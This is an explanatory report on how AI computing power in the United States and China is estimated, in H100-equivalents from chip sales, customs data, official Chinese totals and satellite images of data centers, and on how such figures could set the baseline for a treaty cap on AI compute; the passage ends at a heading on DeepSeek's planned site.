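# Measuring the US–China gap in AI computing power as the starting point for a treaty cap

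## What a compute baseline is and how AI computing power is counted

A compute baseline is the agreed quantity of AI computing power that negotiators would use to calculate the limits in an arms-control treaty. "Compute" means the capacity to do arithmetic at the speed and scale that modern AI requires. It comes from specialized chips, which governments can in principle count, as they once counted missiles and warships. Most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, so proposals for international limits on AI usually begin with them.

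No treaty capping AI computing power is in force. To agree on one, the US and Chinese governments would first need to settle how much computing power each country already has, and neither has published an inventory of chips that the other could check. For its estimate *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. The available figures are therefore estimates by outside researchers, who work from company accounts, press reports and satellite images.

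### Chips, stock and annual additions

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to do the many parallel calculations that AI requires. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Developers use these chips for training, which sets a model's internal values by running large amounts of data through it, and for inference, which runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Many chips can do either job, so a count of chips measures a country's capacity but not how the country is using it.

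By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That total approximates the world's installed stock, which is all the capacity in place at a given date. Annual additions are the capacity produced, bought or installed in one year.

The difference matters because additions are growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, each year's additions are about 2.5 times the previous year's, and the latest twelve months would account for about 60% of all capacity ever delivered. A treaty that limited only new chips would not limit the existing stock, but without a cap, that stock would become a small part of the total within a couple of years.

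Counts of "installed" chips can include chips that aren't running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind many published comparisons, is meant to count chips that are delivered and ready for use, but some of these wait for months before a data center switches them on. It also doesn't subtract chips that have worn out or gone out of service. Because the total is growing so fast, this omission probably changes it very little, though a treaty inspector would presumably want to know which chips still work.

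Chip companies rarely disclose how many units they sell, so researchers usually estimate the number by dividing revenue by price. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the method in detail. For example, analysts estimated that the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, brought in over $12 billion in 2024. At about $12,000 a chip, that is around a million chips. Sales of $4.6 billion in the spring of 2025, at a slightly lower price, add roughly 400,000 more. In the full model, the researchers repeat this division thousands of times with different plausible prices and revenue shares, and report the median and a 90% interval, the range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Most of these intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the median.

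### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in power that adding them up one by one would be misleading. The usual remedy is to express every chip as a multiple of one reference chip, Nvidia's H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI defines the H100-equivalent, or H100e, by peak arithmetic speed:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

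Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. The H20 has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed (more exactly, 0.1496 times). ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates Chinese purchases of the H20 at 1,495,352 chips, which count as about 224,000 H100e (1,495,352 × 0.1496). The purchase figure comes from a model rather than a count of chips, so it is less precise than its seven digits suggest.

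The "8-bit" in the definition refers to how many binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer digits makes the numbers less precise but the arithmetic faster, and halving the digits usually doubles the speed. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because developers now use that format widely for both inference and training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that instead defines the H100-equivalent at 16 bits, as 990 trillion operations per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the draft, also gives this capacity as a "total processing performance" of 15,840, which is 990 multiplied by 16 bits. The two definitions give the same ratio to an H100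 for most chips, because most chips double in speed when the digits are halved, but different ratios for any chip that doesn't.

A total quoted without its number format is much harder to use. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's estimate cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the operations are 16-bit, or about 0.8 million if they are 8-bit. A national total like this also doesn't show which chips it includes or who runs them.

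H100e measures a chip's specifications on paper and leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor. This is why the H20 can have a low score even though ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference.

### The three choices in a baseline

Any baseline combines three decisions, and negotiators could agree on one while fighting over the others.

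The parties to a treaty would have to decide what to count. A country's computing power might mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own anywhere, or the chips its companies use. The last includes rented compute, which is capacity that a customer uses over the internet without owning the chips, often from another country. If an American firm owns a data center in Malaysia that serves a Chinese developer, the chips count toward Malaysia's total by territory, the United States' by ownership and China's by use. Researchers already measure some of these separately. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*, for example, estimates the compute that AI developers use rather than the compute they own. A treaty could also count only large training sites, meaning data centers or campuses whose chips can work together on one training run.

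They would also have to pick a base date, the day to which the measurement applies. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the installed stock grows at about the same rate, so setting the base date a year later would more than double the measured stock.

A treaty would also need a rule for setting the cap. Suppose country A holds 100 units of computing power and country B holds 10. A proportional freeze holds each country at its own baseline, so A stays at 100 and B at 10. A looser version fixes only the ratio between them, so both could double, to 200 and 20. A common ceiling sets the same limit for both, regardless of baseline. With a ceiling of 100, A must stop building while B may grow tenfold. With a ceiling of 50, A must switch off half its chips while B may still grow fivefold.

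A freeze sets each country's limit at its baseline, so if inspectors credit B with 8 units when it holds 10, B has to give up two working units or hide them. Under a common ceiling of 50, the same error doesn't change what B may hold, although A would still want to know how far behind B is before agreeing to cut.

Scher and colleagues cite Cold War precedents for both kinds of rule. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of strategic ballistic missile launchers on each side. The START treaty of 1991 gave both sides the same limits: 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers.

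### What existing proposals would limit

Most published proposals would limit training without limiting the size of a country's chip stock. They state their limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total amount of arithmetic in a training run. Chip capacity is measured in FLOP per second, so the total a group of chips can perform depends on how long they run. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A site with 100,000 H100e would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

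The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. These limits are the same for every party. The draft sets no national baseline and no ceiling on the chips a country may own, but each party must submit a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100e within 120 days, listing the type and quantity of its chips, and update it at least every 90 days. An executive council, initially the United States and China, may also limit total annual production of AI chips so that nobody accumulates the capacity for a quick breakout. The council doesn't have to use this power, and the draft sets no production limit and gives no formula for dividing production between countries. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an annotated version on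 the website of the related book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits and the same 16-H100e threshold.

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap would initially prohibit AI systems developed with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those developed with more than 10²¹. States would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of hardware, but this treaty also would not assign any country a baseline. It counts 32-bit operations, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft counts 16-bit ones, so their limits of 10²⁴ FLOP are not quite equivalent.

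*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include caps on chip production. Where the proposals specify thresholds, these are uniform numbers, not shares of what each country holds. A US–China cap on total computing power would therefore extend the existing drafts. Their registries would supply the data, but nobody has yet written the rule for turning it into national limits.

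The closest thing to such a rule is a proposal in American export policy. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, describe Representative John Moolenaar's proposal to approve chip exports only while total US data-center compute is at least ten times China's. The US government would apply this rule alone, and it would limit Chinese purchases but not American construction. It would still require up-to-date totals for both countries. For China, Phillips-Robins and Tan write, analysts would have to estimate the existing stock of chips, factory output, legal imports, smuggling and how long the chips last. They warn that if officials update the ratio only once a year, one bad estimate could lead them to wrongly approve or block a year's worth of orders.

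### Why China's chips come from several channels

That list is long largely because of US export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and other advanced chips, based on both arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slower connections. In October 2023 the department restricted those chips too and tightened the limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had low arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. The government extended the controls to the H20 in April 2025, partly loosened them later that year, and issued rules for sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026.

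Each round left a layer of legally bought chips in China, as ChinaTalk's estimates show:

| Nvidia chip | Main period of legal sale in China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

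The H20 makes up more than three-quarters of these chips but only half of their H100e. Including a small number of AMD chips, the legal purchases total just over 460,000 H100e (90% interval 395,000 to 570,000). ChinaTalk is most sure of this part of China's supply because the sellers are public companies that publish accounts.

As it became harder to buy chips legally, Chinese developers turned to other sources of computing power. Smugglers brought in restricted chips, though probably in significant numbers only from 2024, because until late 2023 buyers could legally get Nvidia chips that were barely worse. Huawei and other Chinese firms made their own chips. Chinese companies also rented capacity in data centers abroad, where the controls on remote use are weak. Company reports give some information about Chinese chip production, but smugglers have strong reasons to hide their shipments,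 and cloud companies do not publish records of who rents what.

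## Published estimates of each country's share

Published estimates put China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5% to 15% and the United States' share at about 70% to 78%. Each estimate starts from a different kind of evidence: announcements of new supercomputers, chip companies' accounts, customs records, or the amount of AI work that Chinese firms seem to be doing. The estimates also differ in what they count as a country's computing power, which explains most of the spread in the figures for China.

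### Known supercomputers

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of about 500 AI supercomputers from web searches, company announcements and existing rankings, and recorded the chips, owner and location of each. As of early 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the total performance on the list and China about 15%. The split was the same when Epoch AI updated the data in May 2025.

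The researchers estimate that their list covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They believe each country's share of the list is still broadly representative, but with coverage this low, the shares could be far off. The list contains five times as much American capacity as Chinese. If it included 20% of Chinese capacity but only 10% of American capacity, the true ratio would be ten to one.

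The estimated shares could be off in either direction. Google discloses little about where it uses its TPUs, so the list misses much of a very large American fleet. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who charted Epoch AI's data through July 2025, warn that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are best read as lower bounds. Even if the list undercounts Chinese capacity, it could overstate China's share, because it also misses most American capacity.

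The survey also counted only systems that stood on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time they started up. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of those chips to qualify. A country with many small data centers would score lower in this survey than in a count of all its chips.

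### Chips by owner

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) gives the lowest figure for China. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70%. Google had about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million.

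For the explorer, Epoch AI's researchers divided worldwide chip sales among the buyers. According to its *Methodology*, the Chinese total combines Nvidia's revenue from the chips it designed for China, its disclosures about earlier sales there, and every Ascend chip that Huawei has sold. For the American companies, the researchers started from Nvidia's repeated disclosure that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue. They used analysts' estimates to split that half among the individual companies, then checked the result against each company's capital spending. They counted TPUs as Google's property and Trainium chips as Amazon's.

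The method covers far more of the world's capacity than the supercomputer survey, and it doesn't depend on anyone announcing a data center. But Epoch AI has no full breakdown of a large remainder labeled "Other", which is mostly Nvidia chips, so the explorer gives no complete total for the United States. The 70% is a minimum because it leaves out xAI and every other American owner outside the top five.

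The 5% figure for China excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI did not model, and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also excludes the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers, because Epoch AI's Chinese category covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. The researchers acknowledge that smuggling may be significant but doubt that it could supply the millions of chips needed to come close to the American cloud companies.

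China's share has also been falling, while the five American companies' share of the world total rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. China's decline probably accounts for part of the difference between the 15% in the 2025 survey and the 5% here, although the two methods differ too much to say how large a part.

### Chips by destination

In October 2026 Epoch AI released a third set of shares, derived mainly from customs records. According to the summary in its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The method works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips (joining the processor to its memory) in Taiwan, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Researchers can therefore follow exports from Taiwan to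 the countries that receive them, and add China's domestic production separately.

The news report also gives a US share of 78% for the first half of 2026, and a Chinese share of 18% by number of chips. The 18% is higher than the 10% because many of China's chips are less powerful. The report describes Epoch AI both as independent and as part of the University of Washington, so its details deserve some caution.

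If the 72% covers deliveries through June 2026, the US share is rising quickly. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, the first half of 2026 would account for more than a third of all deliveries since 2022. The US share was 78% in that half-year, so its share of earlier deliveries must have been about 69% to give 72% overall.

Customs data count chips by territory, so they leave out American companies' data centers abroad. This is one reason the US share here is barely higher than what five American companies own alone. For China, the 10% covers domestic chips from any maker and possibly some smuggled ones. Epoch AI has found servers from Malaysia in China's import records that are missing from Malaysia's export records, so at least part of the hidden trade shows up in Chinese data.

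### ChinaTalk's two totals

The 5% and 10% figures both leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to include it and published two estimates of all the computing power that China can use. Both came to about 2.8 million H100e.

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimated China's AI computing power by counting chips from every source. The count includes 460,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) bought legally, 452,000 smuggled in, 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers and 1,026,000 in rented capacity. The total is 2.84 million, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk calls this about an eighth of the world's 20 million H100e, but it is 14%, which is closer to a seventh.

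The interval is probably wider than it needs to be. Its ends almost exactly match the sums of the four component ranges' low ends (1.75 million) and high ends (4.8 million). That would be right if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some would cancel out, and a rough calculation gives about 2.2 to 4.0 million. However, the ranges for smuggling and rented capacity come from simulations whose inputs are partly guesses. When prosecutors revealed a plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, Zakaria's median estimate of 2025 smuggling rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

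Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, worked from the other end and asked how many chips China's AI workloads require. The calculation has five steps:

1. Inference across the country needs about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep some capacity spare. Dividing by 0.55 gives about 431,000 H100e.
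3. Training adds about 128,000 H100e.
4. The sum, about 558,000 H100e, is the smallest fleet that could do this work.
5. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, since others are in transit, waiting for installation or held in reserve. Dividing by 0.20 gives 2.8 million.

Each step rests on rough inputs. The largest item in inference is business use of AI models through programming interfaces, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino got this figure by estimating American business use, partly from OpenAI's disclosures about its biggest customers, and assuming that China's is 40% as large. Surveillance, military and industrial systems account for another 45,000, the number Corvino trusts least. About 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e in total, at roughly 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each per day.

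For training, Corvino started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised the figure by half, suspecting that Chinese developers underreport. Corvino then scaled this up to cover five large developers, ten medium-sized ones, five state or military organizations and other kinds of model, which gave about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A cluster that trains for four months a year at 80% utilization provides 2,336 hours per chip, so this total would require about 128,000 H100e.

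### How much the agreement proves

Zakaria and Corvino compared their numbers only after finishing, so neither adjusted a result to match the other's. Still, the match is weak evidence, because Corvino's total depends heavily on the last step, which assumes what share of the fleet is working. Corvino chose 20% based on conversations and the range that others usually propose. The total would be 1.9 million H100e at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%, a sensitivity Corvino calls "dire". An estimate that could reasonably have landed anywhere between those totals would have overlapped with most supply-side counts.

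Idle chips also seem to be counted twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 H100e already include idle chips, because step 2 allows for quiet hours and the training figure allows for eight months a year without training. If the 20% applies to chips in use, the right starting point is 237,000 H100e for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing that sum by 0.20 gives a stock of about 1.4 million H100e, half of what Zakaria counted.

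The 20% figure is also hard to reconcile with rented capacity, which makes up more than a third of Zakaria's total. Companies own idle chips because deliveries outpace installation, but they have less reason to rent chips that sit idle 80% of the time.

Corvino's method is more useful as a rough floor. If the workload estimates are about right, China can't be using only 200,000 or 300,000 H100e. Zakaria is confident only that the total is correct within an order of magnitude, and Corvino writes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. In a later article, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, ChinaTalk restated the result as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e and cautioned that a single total is only a partial measure.

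### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes its own figure for what it calls intelligent computing power. An annual report that the National Data Administration released in June 2026 puts the total at 1,590,000 petaflops (PFLOPS) at the end of 2025, the same number that a ChinaTalk reader attributed to a government speech. 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, a story for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the number format as FP16 (16-bit), so the total equals about 1.6 million H100s, not 0.8 million. The same conversion holds for Colossus, whose 200,000 chips have a combined 16-bit performance of 200,000 PFLOPS, or one each. The official total is therefore about 8% of a world stock of 20 million H100e.

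Other official figures make it possible to follow the total over time:

| Date | Chinese agency | PFLOPS | Number format | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (announced) | National Data Administration | 780,000 | Not given | 0.8 million if 16-bit |
| End of 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590,000 | 16-bit | 1.6 million |
| End of July 2026 | National Data Administration | 2,450,000 | 16-bit | 2.5 million |
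| End of September 2026 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 2,592,000 | Not given | 2.6 million if 16-bit |

The August 2025 figure comes from Xinhua (2025), *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally*; the July 2026 figure from 高 and 向 (2026), *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*; and the September 2026 figure from 周 and 赵 (2026), *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*.

Between the announcement in August 2025 and the end of that year, the total in the series grew by the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s, more than all the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count (about 700,000 H100e). China could hardly have installed so much in four months from the sources known to outside researchers. Perhaps the August figure was already out of date when the agency announced it, or officials later widened the range of hardware they count. The industry ministry's data also suggest one of these explanations.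 The ministry reported growth of 146% over the year to September 2026, which implies about 1,050,000 PFLOPS in September 2025, a third more than the data agency had announced a month earlier.

The market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur gave a still lower estimate. 谷 reported that they put China's total at 725,300 PFLOPS in 2024 and forecast 1,037,300 for 2025. The official figure for the end of 2025 was about 50% above that forecast.

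Even so, the official total is a better check on ChinaTalk's chip count than the workload estimate is. Excluding rented capacity, Zakaria counts about 1.8 million H100e physically in China, compared with the government's 1.6 million. Chinese officials presumably didn't derive their number from American estimates of Nvidia's and Huawei's sales, so the two figures are largely independent. But they may not cover the same chips. It's unclear from the news reports whether the government's total includes smuggled chips, whose owners have reasons not to declare them, or how many older processors it includes that Epoch AI wouldn't count.

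The government itself may not have a complete view. The national platform that monitors computing power covered only 1,450,000 of the 2,450,000 PFLOPS in July 2026. For the remaining 41%, officials must rely on other sources, such as reports from operators or local governments.

The later official Chinese total, equivalent to 2.6 million H100s in September 2026, is close to ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, but the two are not directly comparable because ChinaTalk's estimate describes an earlier date and includes capacity rented abroad. If the world stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it would have reached about 40 million by the end of September 2026, and the official Chinese total would be between 6% and 7% of it. Dividing the Chinese total by the end-of-2025 world figure gives 13%, but this compares stocks at different dates.

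### From 5% to 14%

The table below lists the main estimates. ChinaTalk and the Chinese government published amounts rather than shares, so the percentages in the last three rows are those amounts divided by a world total of 20 million H100e.

| Estimate | Date it describes | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Early 2025 | Known supercomputers, by location | About 75% | About 15% |
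| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | Leading AI chips, by owner, without smuggled or rented ones | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Since 2022 | Chips by country of arrival, plus Chinese production | 72% | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk, supply | About the end of 2025 | Chips in China plus rented capacity | No estimate | 2.8 million H100e (14%) |
| ChinaTalk, demand | About the end of 2025 | Chips needed for China's workloads | No estimate | 2.8 million H100e (14%) |
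| National Data Administration | End of 2025 | Official national total | No estimate | 1.6 million H100s (8%) |

Most of the difference between 5% and 14% comes from categories that Epoch AI's ownership share leaves out. The next table starts from that share, rounded down to 1 million H100e, and adds ChinaTalk's median estimates for the missing categories.

| Step | Added (million H100e) | China's total | World total | China's share |
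|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought legally, including Huawei's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20.0 | 5.0% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 1.45 | 20.0 | 7.3% |
| Chips from smaller Chinese makers | 0.20 | 1.65 | 20.2 | 8.2% |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1.03 | 2.68 | 20.2 | 13.3% |

The result is 0.16 million H100e short of ChinaTalk's 2.84 million, and the shortfall comes from the first row. ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Huawei chips add up to 1.16 million, whereas Epoch AI's "just over 5%" is at least 1 million. These two figures are close, as expected, because ChinaTalk took its data on legal purchases and Huawei from Epoch AI. With ChinaTalk's number in the first row, the final share is 14%.

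The world total changes in only one row. A smuggled Nvidia chip is already in the 20 million, because Nvidia records the sale whether the chip ends up in Singapore or Shenzhen. Moving it to China's column means taking it out of another, most likely Epoch AI's "Other" category. Adding it to China without subtracting it elsewhere would count the chip twice. The same goes for rented capacity, which already belongs to whoever owns the data center. The smaller Chinese makers are different, since their chips were mostly missing from the world total and enlarge both sides of the fraction. (Epoch AI's sales data do now include one of them, Cambricon, as its *Methodology* for that dataset notes, but ChinaTalk credits Cambricon with only 44,000 H100e.)

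The running total after three rows covers the chips physically in China and comes to 8.2%, compared with Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of 10%. Smuggling may explain some of the remaining difference. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e through 2025, is higher than ChinaTalk's, and using it raises the share in China to 9.2%. Epoch AI also describes those 660,000 as roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million, or 10% of the world's. The estimates of compute in China based on ownership, customs records and smuggled chips are therefore fairly consistent, although Epoch AI produced much of the data behind all three.

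Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. With everything else in the table unchanged, moving from the bottom of that interval to the top raises China's final share from 12.5% to 19%. More recent evidence points toward the upper half of that interval. In December 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes the data. Colossus needs about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would correspond to about a million chips of its type. Some of them may have arrived during 2026, in which case they don't belong in a total for the end of 2025.

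The choice of categories changes the American lead by a factor of almost three. If the United States held 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, in line with the 75% share that 何 attributes to an earlier Epoch AI estimate, it had 15 times as much as China by legal ownership. Moving the smuggled chips from "Other" to China lowers the ratio to about 10 to 1. If negotiators also added chips from the smaller Chinese makers and the rented capacity to China's total, and subtracted the rented chips from the American total, assuming American companies own them, the ratio would be about 5 to 1.

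## The largest training sites in each country

A country's largest training site limits the size of a single training run more directly than its total stock does. A hundred data centers with 10,000 H100e each have as much computing power as one data center with a million. But unless the owner can link the hundred over long distances, only the large data center can be used to train one model on a million H100e.

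The smallest unit a treaty could count is the chip. A building can hold tens of thousands of chips on a fast internal network. A campus is a group of neighboring buildings with the same owner or operator. Linked campuses are separate sites that exchange data during one training run. Epoch AI treats each campus as one AI data center and, as a rule of thumb, expects its buildings to be less than 10 km apart. The buildings don't have to share a network, so the largest data center on Epoch AI's list isn't necessarily the largest group of chips that can train one model.

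### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has had about 81,000 H100e in operation since its third AI building opened in August 2026. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that used to be xAI.

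| | Horinger, August 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | About 440,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100e | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power per H100e | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |

Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much electrical power as Horinger and gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt, giving it about 14 times as much computing power.

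The 7% figure was out of date within weeks, because by late November Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e. That puts Horinger at 5.5% of Colossus 2's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a fourth AI building will probably open in late December and bring the campus to 104,000 H100e, which would return it to 7%. The next building should follow in early 2028 and bring the total to 141,000.

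Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, at 123,000 H100e and projects 388,000 for late 2027. The chips may belong to ByteDance, but Epoch AI labels this speculation. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of Horinger's rack space is empty but describes no such deduction for Ulanqab. The same deduction would reduce Ulanqab's total to about 93,000 H100e, not far above Horinger's.

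### From satellite images to H100e

Huawei hasn't published the number of chips at Horinger. Epoch AI's researchers estimated it from satellite images and Huawei's chip sales, in five steps:

1. They looked for buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI servers. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have few cooling towers, so the researchers left them out. Four finished buildings remained.
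2. They estimated how much heat the cooling units could remove from the type, size and number of units. After an allowance for heat from other equipment, this gave 286 MW of computing power capacity.
3. They multiplied by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, to get about 216 MW. The three buildings already running account for 170 MW of this.
4. They assumed that each building holds the chips that Huawei was selling about four months before it opened, which were mostly 910Cs.
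5. They divided the power by the consumption of each chip and its share of the server, which works out at about 1.5 kW, and counted each 910C as 0.76 H100e.

Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for Horinger, which is 3% to 13% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the summer of 2026.

The cooling model has done fairly well in tests. For a Google building in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The error is much larger if the researchers misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The method also fails for standard Amazon data centers, which have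 no obvious cooling fans outside.

Images also give clues about whether a building is running. At Horinger, the researchers saw what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower, and the colored "ghosts" that appear around fans when the blades are moving. At an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, Hebei, snow lay in some of the fan holes, which suggests those chillers were off, because their warm air would have melted it.

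The 76% occupancy rate is an average for the whole district. If Huawei has filled its own buildings, Horinger has about 107,000 H100e.

Satellite images don't show which chips are in the racks, and an error about the chips can outweigh all the other errors in an estimate. Epoch AI first estimated that half of the Zhangbei site, with 85 MW of power, had 66,000 H100e of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* now estimates 16,000 H100e for the same 85 MW because it assumes the chips are Nvidia H20s. On that assumption, the whole site has 32,000 H100e, well under half of Horinger's capacity, although the two sites have almost the same power. On the earlier assumption, Zhangbei would have had about 130,000 H100e and been the largest site in China.

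The estimate for Colossus 2 is firmer because SpaceX disclosed chip numbers in a filing for investors. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing describes two clusters of about 110,000 processors each and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI calculated 946 MW from the chips and checked this against the site's cooling equipment and gas turbines, which could support slightly less, about 850 MW and 900 MW respectively.

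Such checks are necessary even when an owner announces a site's capacity. Elon Musk had announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but a satellite image showed cooling for only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Governments would also have a reason to exaggerate under a treaty that froze each country at its declared baseline.

### The record since 2024

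Epoch AI has tracked the largest known AI data center since August 2024. Every record holder has been American:

| Date | Largest site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
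| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| Summer 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight (Google) | 2,000,000 |
| November 2027 (projected) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3,500,000 |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta Hyperion | 3,700,000 |

A line fitted to the observations through May 2026 grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. Extended to late November 2026, it gives about 1.4 million H100e, close to the latest estimate for Colossus 2. The growth rate is uncertain because there are so few data points. When the researchers varied the sizes and dates at random, most of the resulting rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

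It isn't clear that the largest site is growing faster than total computing capacity. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023, but annual additions have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The series also shows how far Chinese sites trail American ones in time. Horinger reached 81,000 H100e two years after an American site did. The gap was smaller when Ulanqab reached 123,000 in December 2025, at least nine months after Colossus 1, which had passed that level by mid-February. If Ulanqab grows to 388,000 in September 2027 as projected, it will be almost two years behind.

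### DeepSeek's planned site

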